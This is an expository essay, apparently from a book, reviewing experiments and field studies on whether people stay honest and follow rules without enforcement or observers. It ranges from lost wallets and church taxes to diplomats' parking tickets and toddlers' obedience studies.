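In laboratory studies, lying usually involves the experimenter's money. In 2019 Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd described a much larger test of honesty in ordinary life. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, police stations and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each transparent wallet held a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

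Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, about $94. The rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. The Israeli and Czech restaurant customers likewise returned the larger sum more often.

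Concern for the owner explains part of this. In the same three countries, employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner. But people in a survey also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, which concern for the owner does not easily explain. Cohn and his colleagues think that people want to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. The employees may also have worried more about a complaint if the wallet held cash, although the researchers found no sign that security cameras or bystanders accounted for the results.

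An email to the owner is an imperfect measure of honesty. In 2023 researchers who repeated the experiment in China found that employees who sent no email had often kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect. This casts more doubt on the comparisons between countries than on the effect of money, because the original researchers varied the amount of money at random within each country.

### Is self-image an imagined audience?

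If people behave well to keep a good opinion of themselves, a good deed might let them behave less well afterwards. Psychologists call this moral licensing. A woman who has just given to charity might feel that she has proved her generosity and can now keep the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, but found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

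Replications have given little support to the idea of moral licensing. A well-known experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) describes tests with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed this finding. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019) applies two corrections to the pooled estimate of the effect, which give −0.05 and 0.18.

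Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, asked whether the results depend on who is watching. If licensing comes from private self-image, an audience should make little difference. If it comes from reputation, people should relax only after someone else has seen them do good. Pooling 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, they found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. The corrected evidence favoured licensing by about nine to one when people were observed, and favoured no licensing by a similar margin when they were not.

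The result for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the corrected estimate could be from 0 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also did not assign people at random to be observed, so the experiments with observed participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. They regard the evidence about private motives as inconclusive, partly because few of the experiments set out to test those motives. People may not think about their self-image after a good deed unless something prompts them to.

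Even if licensing requires an audience, private self-image could still stop people from cheating. A customer might want to see herself as honest and never treat an earlier donation as permission to keep extra change given to her by mistake. But the result does count against the simple view that people privately keep track of their good deeds and use them to excuse later bad ones.

Other experiments show that real audiences matter, though sometimes only a little. Spiekermann describes one in which 701 people recruited through a German newspaper decided how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. Some of those with €3,000 could give €500 and let the stranger believe that this was half of the smaller sum. When the stranger would not learn the true amount, 7.6% gave exactly €500, compared with 2.6% when the stranger would learn it. In both cases the givers knew how much they were keeping,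 so the difference must come from what the stranger would think.

Larson and Capra's students had no real audience of that kind, since nobody could connect any of them with a choice. About half still preferred not to know how their choices would affect their partners. Perhaps they wanted to avoid their own disapproval, or imagined someone else's. Adam Smith thought these were much the same. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he says we judge our own conduct by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see it. If he was right, a person can care about an audience even when she is alone, so removing every real observer will not show whether her standards are her own.

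## What people do when a rule is not enforced or nobody is watching

Researchers have studied how people behave without enforcement by using an artificial rule in a computer game and two real rules that the authorities left unenforced for years: a German church tax and New York's parking laws for diplomats. Other researchers have varied who can see what people do.

### Waiting at a red light for no reason

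Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied 14,034 people, most of them online workers in the United States, using a deliberately dull computer game. The player clicks once to send a circle across the screen to a red traffic light, which turns green after 12 seconds, and again to send it on to a finishing line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth $1, and loses one unit every second. She reads in the instructions that the rule is to wait for green, but also that she will earn most by reaching the line as fast as possible. Nobody punishes her for jumping the light. According to the paper's supplement, players usually earn $0.85 if they jump the light and $0.35 if they wait, so obeying the rule costs them about 50 cents.

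The researchers distinguish four motives for obeying a rule: respect for the rule itself, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others. In the basic game, outside incentives favour jumping and nobody else gains or loses, so only respect for the rule and social expectations should make anyone wait.

Of the players who went straight into the game, 70.0% waited at the traffic light, compared with 57.8% of those who first had to answer two questions about what they would earn by waiting and by jumping the light. Some of the first group had probably not noticed that waiting cost them money, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many people follow the rule when they know it costs them money. Habits from real roads don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey area, 59.7% of players still waited for the cross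 to disappear.

To find out how much waiting depends on other people, Gächter and colleagues asked one group whether they would wait if 0–20% of others did, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 81–100%. One of the answers determined each person's pay. In the lowest range, 28.5% chose to wait, compared with 56% in the highest. A second group answered similar questions about how many people disapproved of jumping, and the share who waited rose from 35% to 56% as disapproval became more common. About a fifth of each group waited in every scenario, and roughly a third waited in none.

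A final set of experiments, all of which included the questions about earnings, added motives one at a time.

| Condition | Obeyed the rule | Would obey whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| No victim and no punishment | 54.6% | 27% |
| Jumping the light cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% risk of losing all earnings from the game | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% risk | 77.8% | 57% |

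More than half of players waited at the light when jumping it would have earned them more on average, and over a fifth jumped it when waiting would have earned them more. For players who are indifferent to risk and care only about money, Becker's rule predicts that nobody would wait in the first three conditions and everybody would wait in the fourth. Jumping is worth 76.5 cents on average at a 10% risk of punishment and 8.5 cents at a 90% risk, against 35 cents for waiting, so the two choices break even at a risk of about 59%.

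### How much of this is inner motive?

Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, and that punishment and concern for others add to it. Their results support this, at least in this game. With no threat and no victim, 54.6% of people obeyed the rule, compared with 77.8% under the strong threat, so roughly seven in ten of those who obeyed under the strong threat would presumably have obeyed with no threat and no victim.

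However, the smaller increases do not show how strong the other motives are, because a threat can change the conduct only of people who would otherwise disobey. About 38% of players broke the rule under the weak threat, and the strong threat reduced that share by two-fifths. Enforcement therefore had a large effect on the people it could affect. Some of the players who obeyed under the weak threat may also have feared punishment, but the comparison cannot detect their fear because they would have waited anyway.

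The 27% who would obey regardless are the best evidence for internalisation, but the figure is uncertain. It averages the answers of two groups, one that considered what others did and one that considered what others thought. Nobody answered both sets of questions, so the share who would obey regardless of both might be lower. The estimate also comes from only 152 people, with a confidence interval of 20% to 34%.

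Gächter and colleagues call this unconditional obedience "intrinsic respect for rules", meaning that people follow the rule for its own sake, not that they enjoy waiting. They infer it by removing the other motives they can think of, so what remains may also include habit or a wish to avoid feeling bad. People prone to shame were more likely to wait, which suggests that some of them had only partly internalised the rule, at the stage self-determination theory calls introjection.

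Some participants may have feared sanctions even in the basic game. Online workers need the people who hire them to approve their work, and these experiments were open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 90%. A worker might have worried that ignoring an instruction would damage her record. Gächter and colleagues reply that 60% of students also waited in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, where approval ratings did not matter. However, the experimenter there knew who the students were, which could have worried them in a way it could not worry the anonymous online workers. Still, the two results were so similar that fear for their ratings probably does not explain most of the workers' waiting.

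The remaining obedience in the basic game, about 28 percentage points, fits the fourth position best, because it seems to come from people whose choice depends on others. Nearly 80% of people who judged the game as outsiders thought most people would find waiting very appropriate, and the median guess was that 60% of players would wait. People formed these expectations even though the rule had no purpose and most of them had only just read it.

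This obedience did not fade in a group that played the game alone three times after answering the questions about earnings. Their rate of obedience was 50% in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. If the obedience were only a habit learned under surveillance, it should have faded with experience, though three rounds of a short game are not much time to unlearn a habit.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 381 online workers, and only 25% obeyed, a much lower figure than before. They distrust this result because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Of those with experience, 15% obeyed, compared with 32% of the rest. Bad data are a likely explanation, but experienced workers may also have learned that such rules are not enforced. Excluding the doubtful cases left only 40 people who had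 played the traffic-light version, too few to settle the question.

### Obeying a rule and acting morally

Participants may have waited simply because a researcher told them to. Psychologists call this experimenter demand and usually treat it as a flaw. Gächter and colleagues argue that a rule is itself a demand, and that they set out to study whether people respond to one. That is a fair defence of an experiment on obedience, but it limits what the experiment can show about morality.

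The traffic-light rule protects nobody, and Turiel would call it conventional because waiting would stop mattering if the experimenter withdrew the rule. The player who waits can cite no reason except the instruction, unlike a restaurant customer who returns extra change to spare the waiter a loss. Someone who follows pointless instructions may also follow harmful ones. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they thought were electric shocks, up to the machine's highest level, because an experimenter told them to continue. Gächter and colleagues themselves note that people obey rules that demand atrocities.

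The condition with the Red Cross donation comes closer to a moral choice. It raised obedience by 6.8 percentage points, which gives modest support to the view that people care about others without enforcement. But 39% of players still cost the charity $1 to gain about 50 cents. A donation to a large organisation is a weak test of sympathy because the players, unlike Batson's participants who watched Elaine, did not see anyone in need.

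The donation may also have led more people to obey the rule unconditionally. The share who would wait whatever others did or thought rose from 27% to 39%. Turiel would expect this once breaking the rule harms someone. However, the groups were small, and the researchers did not ask people for their reasons.

### Rule-breaking spreads

To test how people act when they see others break a rule, rather than how they say they would act, Gächter and colleagues showed players between one and six other circles, which replayed the moves of earlier participants. Of the players who saw no other circles in that round, 77% waited for the light. Seeing everyone else wait made little difference. Among players who saw at least two others, a single rule-breaker reduced obedience by about eight percentage points, and when all six broke the rule, 55% still waited. Players who had seen rule-breaking were also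 more likely to jump the light when they next played alone.

A follow-up study tested whether it matters who breaks the rule. If people copy others to feel that they belong, as in Kelman's idea of identification, a rule-breaker from their own group should influence them more than a rule-breaker from outside it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, divided 7,033 people into groups according to whether they saw a dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. Each person then steered a circle to a fork, where the rule was to take the path that paid 50 cents instead of the one that paid $1. Obeying no longer meant waiting, which ruled out patience as an explanation.

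Before choosing, participants watched seven others make the same choice. In some versions all seven obeyed, and in others one broke the rule. The researchers also varied how many of the seven belonged to the participant's own group and whether the rule-breaker did. Seeing a violation made participants more likely to break the rule, although most still obeyed. Whether the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's group made no difference.

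This favours the fourth position, but not the version in which people follow rules out of loyalty to their group. Participants seem to have treated the violation as information about how seriously people take the rule. Although the grouping was trivial, people in a pilot experiment favoured those who saw the same colours about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side. Loyalty might still matter more among friends or colleagues, whose opinion has consequences.

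People seem less likely to copy others' lying than to copy others who break an arbitrary rule. In the die-roll experiments by Abeler and his colleagues, participants' beliefs about what others reported made no clear difference to their own reports. In Bicchieri's terms, many people may treat truth-telling as a moral norm and an experimenter's arbitrary rule as a social norm.

### A church tax that nobody enforced

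Following a rule in a laboratory experiment costs people only cents, but the Protestant church in a metropolitan area of Bavaria charges its members a local tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. Members work out what they owe and transfer the money themselves. The tax is legally required, and the church had the right to check payments against state income tax records, but it had never done so. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) linked the payment records to the income tax records, so they could see what each member owed and paid.

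Among members who received the church's usual letter, 20.9% paid at least what they owed. The rest paid too little, and about 92% of them paid nothing. This is strong evidence for the enforcement view, since four out of five people broke the law when they could do so safely. But Becker's rule predicts that nobody will pay, and one in five paid in full. Of those, 44.5% gave more than they owed, by nearly 50% on average.

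Members might have paid because they wrongly believed that the church checked. To test this, the researchers sent some of them a letter saying that it did not. The letter made no significant difference to people who had been paying in full, so a mistaken fear of being checked does not explain why they paid. Some members may still have paid because they believed God was watching. In most parishes only 1% to 9% of members went to church regularly, but attendance is weak evidence of what those who paid believed.

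Many people paid exactly the tax they owed, even after reading that nobody would check. If they had paid only to support the church, their contributions should have varied smoothly, without clustering at that amount. Dwenger and colleagues see the exact payments as evidence of a duty to obey the law, which would favour internalisation. They doubt that guilt was the main motive, because guilt about underpaying should have left few payments just below the amount owed and more just above it, and this pattern did not appear. A simpler explanation for some of the exact payments is that people who decided to give something looked up the official amount and paid it.

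Some letters in the trial, which covered almost 40,000 people in 2012, also warned that the church would check 10%, 20% or 50% of members. Earlier underpayers who received these warnings were almost 30% more likely to increase their payments than those who had read that nobody would check. But the average share of the tax that they left unpaid fell by only about 3%, and a 50% chance of a check worked no better than a 10% chance. Compared with the usual letter, a shorter, clearer one without any threat had a similar effect to the threats. Some members had therefore failed to pay because the usual letter was confusing, not because they had weighed up the risks.

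Another letter said that the church would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Many people responded by paying a little over €10, as Becker would expect. Dwenger and colleagues estimate that this letter raised payments by 45% among the people it could affect, compared with 29% for the letter that threatened to check half of all members. None of the letters mentioned a penalty, and the church did not impose one, so serious enforcement would probably have had a larger effect.

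### Did the threats weaken people's own motives?

*Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, concludes that the threats of enforcement did not cause crowding out. Crowding out is a fall in a person's own motive to act well, caused by an outside incentive. Members who had been paying from a sense of duty might have resented the threats or decided that paying no longer showed good character, but the threats had no significant effect on people who had paid in full the year before.

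Rewards had mixed effects. Some letters offered members who paid at least €5 a chance to win money, to have a newspaper thank them by name, or both. People who had been paying more than they owed became more likely to increase their payments, while people who had underpaid paid even less. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that the rewards made the tax look voluntary. This would please people who thought of their payment as a gift and reassure people who did not want to pay.

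A second Bavarian trial, reported in *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?* (Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke, 2016), suggests that the conclusion about crowding out may apply only to people with a firm commitment. The Catholic Church in another urban area had a similar levy, which was legally a tax but which the church had always requested as a donation. About 9% of members paid. Some members received a letter saying that the levy was legally a tax but that the church regarded it as voluntary. Among people who had given before, the least committed were about 19% less likely to pay after this letter than similar people whose letter simply asked for a donation, while regular givers did not react.

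When the letter called the tax compulsory instead of asking for a donation, occasional givers paid about the same and people who had never given paid more. Boyer and colleagues think that the legal demand weakened occasional givers' own motives but also pressured them to pay, and that the two effects cancelled out. The people Dwenger and colleagues classed as intrinsically motivated had, on average, paid in full in about two of the previous three years. They were mostly regular payers, which may be why the threats did not discourage them.

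### Diplomats' parking in New York

New York police could ticket diplomats' parked cars, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make the owners pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats at the United Nations left more than 150,000 parking tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used these records to compare diplomats from 149 countries living under the same rule in the same city.

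Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had essentially none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. The raw correlation was only 0.18, but after adjusting for the number of diplomats in each mission, a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. National income did not account for the link, so Norway's diplomats probably did not have fewer unpaid tickets just because they could afford garages.

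In October 2002 the city gained the power to take away a car's diplomatic plates if its owner left several tickets unpaid. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98%. A comparison that includes paid tickets implies a fall of about 97%, so diplomats must have changed how they parked rather than simply started paying their fines. This is the clearest result in favour of enforcement among these field studies.

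The same records show that many diplomats parked legally without enforcement. Enforcement alone cannot explain why Norwegians did so when Egyptians did not, since neither had to pay. The difference between more and less corrupt countries remained after 2002, although diplomats offended much less. Fisman and Miguel attribute it to norms that diplomats brought from home. That explanation is compatible with internalisation, but it also fits the fourth position, because a Norwegian diplomat works among Norwegians who may expect him to park legally.

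Diplomats who were immune from fines could still face other sanctions. In *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), an earlier version of the study, Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that a diplomat from a country with little corruption might face more embarrassment at home if the press found out about his tickets. Unpaid tickets fell temporarily by about 80% after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the law had not changed. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats may have feared police harassment or bad publicity for their countries.

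Diplomats got parking tickets more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the published study found the largest increases among diplomats from less corrupt countries. This is harder for defenders of internalisation to explain. The enforcement view predicts that good behaviour will fade in this way when people learn that a rule is not enforced. The fourth position predicts it too, if newcomers notice that their colleagues park illegally. Either way, the good habits of some diplomats seem to have depended partly on surroundings they had left behind.

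### Giving in secret

Removing the penalty for breaking a rule doesn't stop people from being watched. Economists have tried to remove both the penalty and the observer with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. Across many experiments, people give away about 28% of the money on average. Nobody can punish them for keeping everything, but the experimenter usually knows how much they gave.

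In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith described a double-blind version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. Neither the recipient nor the experimenter could tell who had given what. Students took envelopes to a private place, most of them containing ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each student removed ten items and sealed the rest for the recipient, so every envelope was equally thick. A few envelopes had held only blank slips from the start, so an envelope without money did not prove that a student had kept it all. About two-thirds of the students who had money to give gave nothing, compared with about a fifth in more ordinary versions of the game.

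The elaborate procedure may have changed more than anonymity, so this result may not mean that people give mainly to impress the experimenter. Students who saw such efforts to hide their choices could have concluded that the experimenters expected them to keep the money. In 2012, Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder kept the procedures as similar as possible, varied only whether the experimenter could identify people, and found no significant effect on giving. Some students in the original double-blind experiment also gave money away despite the secrecy, which neither punishment nor reputation explains.

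Other research suggests that people care more about the recipient's opinion than the experimenter's. In experiments published in 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people choose how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave without the recipient learning about the game. In one experiment, 9 of 21 people took the $9. Someone who wanted money could have kept all $10, and someone who cared about the recipient could have given some away, so neither motive explains taking the $9. When the recipient would not learn where any money came from, only 1 of 24 people took the offer. Those who gave up $1 to leave seem to have wanted to avoid falling short of someone's expectations, which fits the fourth position.

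The largest summary of this research, a 2018 meta-analysis by Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson, combined 134 effects from 117 papers with 788,164 participants. It found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and behaving prosocially. This is roughly what would happen if 57% of observed people and 43% of unobserved people were more generous than the median. The effect was larger when real people were watching than when participants only felt watched. It was also larger when participants' choices had real consequences, and larger in laboratories than online or in the field.

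An effect of this size supports the claim that reputation matters, which defenders of enforcement and of the fourth position both accept. It does not support the stronger claim that most generosity is for show, because much of it continues when people are observed less. The average may also hide large differences between people. A few might give only when someone is watching, while the rest behave the same either way.

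### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have claimed that even a picture of eyes can make people behave better. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts described an experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. The researchers put a picture above the price list, alternating each week between eyes and flowers. They used the amount of milk consumed to measure how many drinks people took, and found that people paid nearly three times as much per litre in the weeks with eyes. If this is right, people respond to signs of surveillance even when they know that a photograph cannot see them. It would support the idea that people who seem to be honest in private are following an old habit of guarding their reputation.

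But the experiment covered only ten weeks in one coffee room. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and her colleagues published two meta-analyses of generosity experiments that used eyes and similar cues. They found no reliable effect on how much people gave or on whether they gave anything.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox reached a different conclusion about bad behaviour. Across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial acts such as littering by 35%. Both conclusions could be right, because the analyses measured different things. Pictures of eyes might remind people that someone could catch them breaking a rule without making them want to appear generous. But the second analysis covers fewer experiments, and a small literature can look more consistent than it is if experiments that find no effect are never published.

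Even where pictures of eyes seem to deter crime, they may only move it. In another study, Nettle and his colleagues put pictures of eyes with a warning to thieves above some of a university's bicycle racks. Thefts there fell by 62%, but they rose by 65% at the racks without pictures. The thieves appear to have moved to other racks, as people would if they feared detection but were still willing to steal. Pictures of eyes are therefore weak evidence for any of the four positions, and their effect is less reliable than that of real observers.

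### Children who know that someone is looking

If children care about others before they care about their reputation, young children should treat people much the same whether or not anyone is watching. Toddlers seem to do this, since they help even when nobody is watching. By the age of five, children behave differently when they are watched.

In 2012, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello gave five-year-olds the chance to take another child's sticker or to give that child one of their own. The children stole less and shared more when another child was watching than when they were alone. Chimpanzees in a comparable experiment behaved the same way whether or not another chimpanzee could see them. The watching child had no obvious power to punish, so the result fits a concern for reputation better than a fear of formal sanctions.

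Kristin Leimgruber and her colleagues published a related study in the same year, in which five-year-olds could give a classmate either one sticker or four. They consistently gave four only when the recipient could see the options, and usually gave one when the recipient could not tell that four had been possible. Greed cannot explain this, because the children got the same number of stickers themselves either way. They may have disliked seeing the other child do better than they did, and overcome this only when their choice would show. The result strongly favours the fourth position over the view that spontaneous kindness governs children's giving, at least by that age.

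An imaginary observer can have a similar effect. In 2011, Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram asked children aged five to nine to play a difficult throwing game by the rules while a hidden camera recorded them. Some children played alone, some played with an adult watching, and some played beside an empty chair after being told that an invisible woman called Princess Alice was sitting in it. Children who believed in Princess Alice resisted cheating about as well as those with a real adult in the room. Those who doubted that she was there cheated only after checking that the chair was empty, for example by feeling it with their hands.

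## Whether parental discipline builds a conscience

Parents want their children to behave well even when the children know nobody is watching, but they disagree about whether punishment helps. If a four-year-old takes his sister's biscuit and his father slaps him, the boy may learn that taking other people's food is wrong, or he may learn only to wait until his father has gone. He may also become so angry with his father that he is less willing to accept the rule.

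Freud thought that fear of a parent's power builds the superego. A defender of enforcement can add that a boy who often gets into trouble for taking his sister's things will form a habit of leaving them alone. But Hoffman thought heavy punishment would distract the boy from his sister's loss, and Piaget thought it would prolong his belief that right and wrong are whatever adults say they are.

Punishment can restrain a child for a while. In experiments in the 1960s, the American psychologist Ross Parke sounded a buzzer when boys reached for certain toys, and then left them alone with the toys. Boys who had heard a loud buzzer touched the toys less than boys who had heard a quiet one. When Parke also gave a reason, such as that the toys might break, the loudness made much less difference. But he tested the boys almost immediately, so his results are weak evidence about the effects of years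 of discipline.

### Eager and half-hearted obedience

Grazyna Kochanska has followed several groups of Iowa children and their families from early childhood. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, observed 108 children with their mothers at 14 months and saw nearly all of them again at 22, 33 and 45 months. At each age, the mother asked her child to put away many toys. She also told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf, and enforced this rule throughout the visit.

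The researchers called eager obedience committed compliance and half-hearted obedience situational compliance. Observers divided the recordings into 30-second segments. A child showed committed compliance if she went from one pile of toys to the next without prompting or clapped as she filled the basket, and situational compliance if she drifted back to playing until her mother stepped in. Near the forbidden toys, a committed child looked without touching, turned away on her own or said something like "no touch". A child complying situationally stopped when her mother intervened but soon hovered around the shelf again.

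Children found it much easier to leave forbidden toys alone than to clear up. Between the ages of 14 and 45 months, committed compliance rose from 40% to 85% of the segments in which children were paying attention to the forbidden toys, but only from 14% to 29% of the segments spent clearing up.

The researchers then observed the child without the mother present. At 33 and 45 months, the mother asked the child to finish clearing up and went to another room for five minutes. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes near the forbidden toys with only a dull sorting task to do, while the mother sat behind a door. After the first minute, a woman the child did not know came in, played with three of the toys and left. The table shows the correlation between committed compliance with the mother and good conduct in her absence, for the same kind of task at the same age.

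| Age | Clearing up alone | Leaving the forbidden toys alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Not tested | 0.16 |
| 22 months | Not tested | 0.37 |
| 33 months | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 45 months | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Apart from the figure for 14 months, these correlations are too strong to be due to chance. They also held over time, although less strongly. For example, committed compliance with the prohibition at 22 months correlated at 0.36 with leaving the toys alone at 33 months and at 0.22 with doing so at 45 months. Situational compliance did not predict later good behaviour. Of its 24 correlations with how children behaved when alone, none was reliably positive and two were reliably negative. Kelman's surveillance test seems to work even with toddlers, since those who needed their mothers to keep them compliant behaved no better than others once their mothers had left.

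However, the results do not show that these children had a general conscience. Those who eagerly left the forbidden toys alone were hardly any more likely to clear up eagerly. More fearful children were better at obeying the prohibition but no better at clearing up, so some of the apparent self-control around the toys may have been timidity. Committed compliance with the mother was also only weakly correlated with cooperation with the experimenter (0.23 at 33 months).

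The children were always tested alone after they were tested with their mothers, so some may have just carried on with what they had been doing. The tests used only one kind of chore and one kind of prohibition, and neither rule protected anyone from harm. Like the traffic-light game, these tasks measure obedience more directly than kindness or honesty. The mothers had volunteered through advertisements and lived with the children's fathers, and 97% of the mothers and 92% of the fathers were white.

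### Forceful mothers and reluctant children

Children who obey eagerly might also behave well alone only because their mothers are gentle, not because eager obedience has anything to do with conscience. To check this, Kochanska and colleagues measured each mother's power assertion, or discipline by force, threat or withdrawal of privileges. Children whose mothers asserted more power obeyed less eagerly, with correlations of −0.27 at 14 months, −0.46 at 33 months and −0.42 at 45 months. They were also somewhat more likely to play with the forbidden toys when alone.

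The researchers then averaged the measures across ages and adjusted for the mother's use of power, the child's sex and, for the forbidden toys, the child's interest in them. A child whose committed compliance in clearing up was one standard deviation above average did 0.37 standard deviations more clearing up alone. The equivalent figure for the forbidden toys was 0.26. The mother's use of power made no detectable difference once the researchers adjusted for how the child complied, so it does not explain why children who complied eagerly behaved better alone.

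This does not show that power assertion is harmless. If force makes children less eager and less eager children behave worse alone, adjusting for eagerness will hide the effect of force. The score also combined acts as different as firmly taking a toy from a child's hand and slapping or shaking the child. Few mothers are likely to slap a child in a university laboratory, so the score may reflect firmness more than violence.

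It is also unclear who was influencing whom. Committed compliance at 22 months correlated at −0.45 with the mother's use of power at 45 months, while her use of power at 22 months correlated at only −0.07 with the child's committed compliance at 45 months. We would expect this if toddlers' reluctance to comply led their mothers to use more power. From 33 to 45 months, though, the two correlations are nearly equal, at −0.26 and −0.23.

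Other studies have tried to allow for the child's influence. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, report that in two groups of families, children of more power-assertive mothers behaved worse when alone, even after adjustment for characteristics such as defiance. Laurin and Joussemet (2017) observed parents disciplining 102 two-year-olds and saw 85 of them again at three and a half. Children whose parents had supported their autonomy, for instance by explaining rules and acknowledging that the rules were annoying, made larger gains in committed compliance. The analysis adjusted for the children's compliance at the start, so this result does not simply reflect parents being nicer to children who already obeyed.

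### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska thought that differences in how children react to the same rebuke could explain why gentle discipline seems to work better in some families than in others. A fearful child feels uneasy after a mild rebuke and so pays attention to what she did wrong. A fearless child may ignore it, but if his mother keeps raising the pressure until he reacts, he may become too angry to care about the rule. Hoffman also favoured moderate pressure, but Kochanska thought the right amount depends on the child.

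Kochanska's results fit this idea. Among fearful children, those with gentler mothers behaved better when alone. Among fearless children, gentleness mattered less, but those who were securely attached to their mothers or had more responsive mothers behaved better. Kochanska and Aksan report the same pattern when researchers measured fearfulness by the skin's electrical response to emotional events instead of by behaviour. In one group of 103 toddlers, discipline and temperament predicted conscience in this way at age four, but less clearly at age five.

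According to Kochanska, a fearless child who obeys his mother does so because he wants to please her and enjoys cooperating with her. She says that mothers and children who respond to each other's wishes and enjoy each other's company have a mutually responsive orientation. In one study, children who had this kind of relationship in their first two years enjoyed being with their mothers more in the third year, and this enjoyment predicted better conduct at about age five. Such a child may at first obey because the relationship matters to him, which Kelman calls identification, and only later come to care about the rule itself.

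Kochanska also measured guilt. An experimenter shows a child an object that is special to her and asks him to be careful with it, but the researchers have rigged it to fall apart in his hands. Observers record whether he looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises. The experimenter then brings back an identical object and tells him she has mended it. Fearful toddlers showed more guilt, and children of power-assertive mothers showed less. Both fearfulness and power assertion predicted later guilt even after adjusting for how guilty the children had seemed earlier. If force built the superego, as Freud believed, children of forceful mothers should have shown more guilt. But the observers could not separate guilt from shame or fear in such young children, and a child who often gets into trouble may also have learned to hide his feelings.

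Early eagerness to obey may have some lasting importance. Kochanska, in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years, moral self*, found that children who had more strongly internalised their parents' rules got better ratings from parents and teachers at 80 months for helping others and keeping rules. The link between internalising the mother's rules and these ratings seemed to depend on the "moral self", or how far children saw themselves as well behaved.

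Kim and Kochanska, in *Evidence for Childhood Origins of Conscientiousness*, followed 102 families until the children were 14, but parents rated only 73 of the children at that age. In a model that allowed for early self-control, sex and family income, children who had complied more eagerly between four and a half and six and a half were more conscientious as teenagers. But the simple correlations between eager compliance and later conscientiousness were only 0.19 for mothers' ratings and 0.20 for fathers', which could be due to chance in a group of this size. Mothers' ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.31, with self-control at ages two and three. Conscientiousness also includes working hard and not wasting time, and a dishonest teenager may do both.

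### Mild and severe threats

Kochanska had to study the discipline parents chose, but experimenters can vary a threat themselves. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) asked 22 children aged about four to rank five toys. The experimenter put each child's second-favourite toy on a table, said he had to leave for a few minutes, and told the child to play with anything except that toy.

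In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home, never come back, and think the child was just a baby. He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, and no child played with the toy under either threat. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half got the mild threat first. Eleven of them later took part in a third version, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy away with him.

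| What the experimenter did | Children who then ranked the toy higher | No change | Children who then ranked it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Made a severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took the toy away without a threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The severe threat did not make the toy more attractive than taking it away did. Singling out a toy, or letting children get bored with the others, seems to have been enough to raise its ranking. The mild threat, however, led some children to like the toy less.

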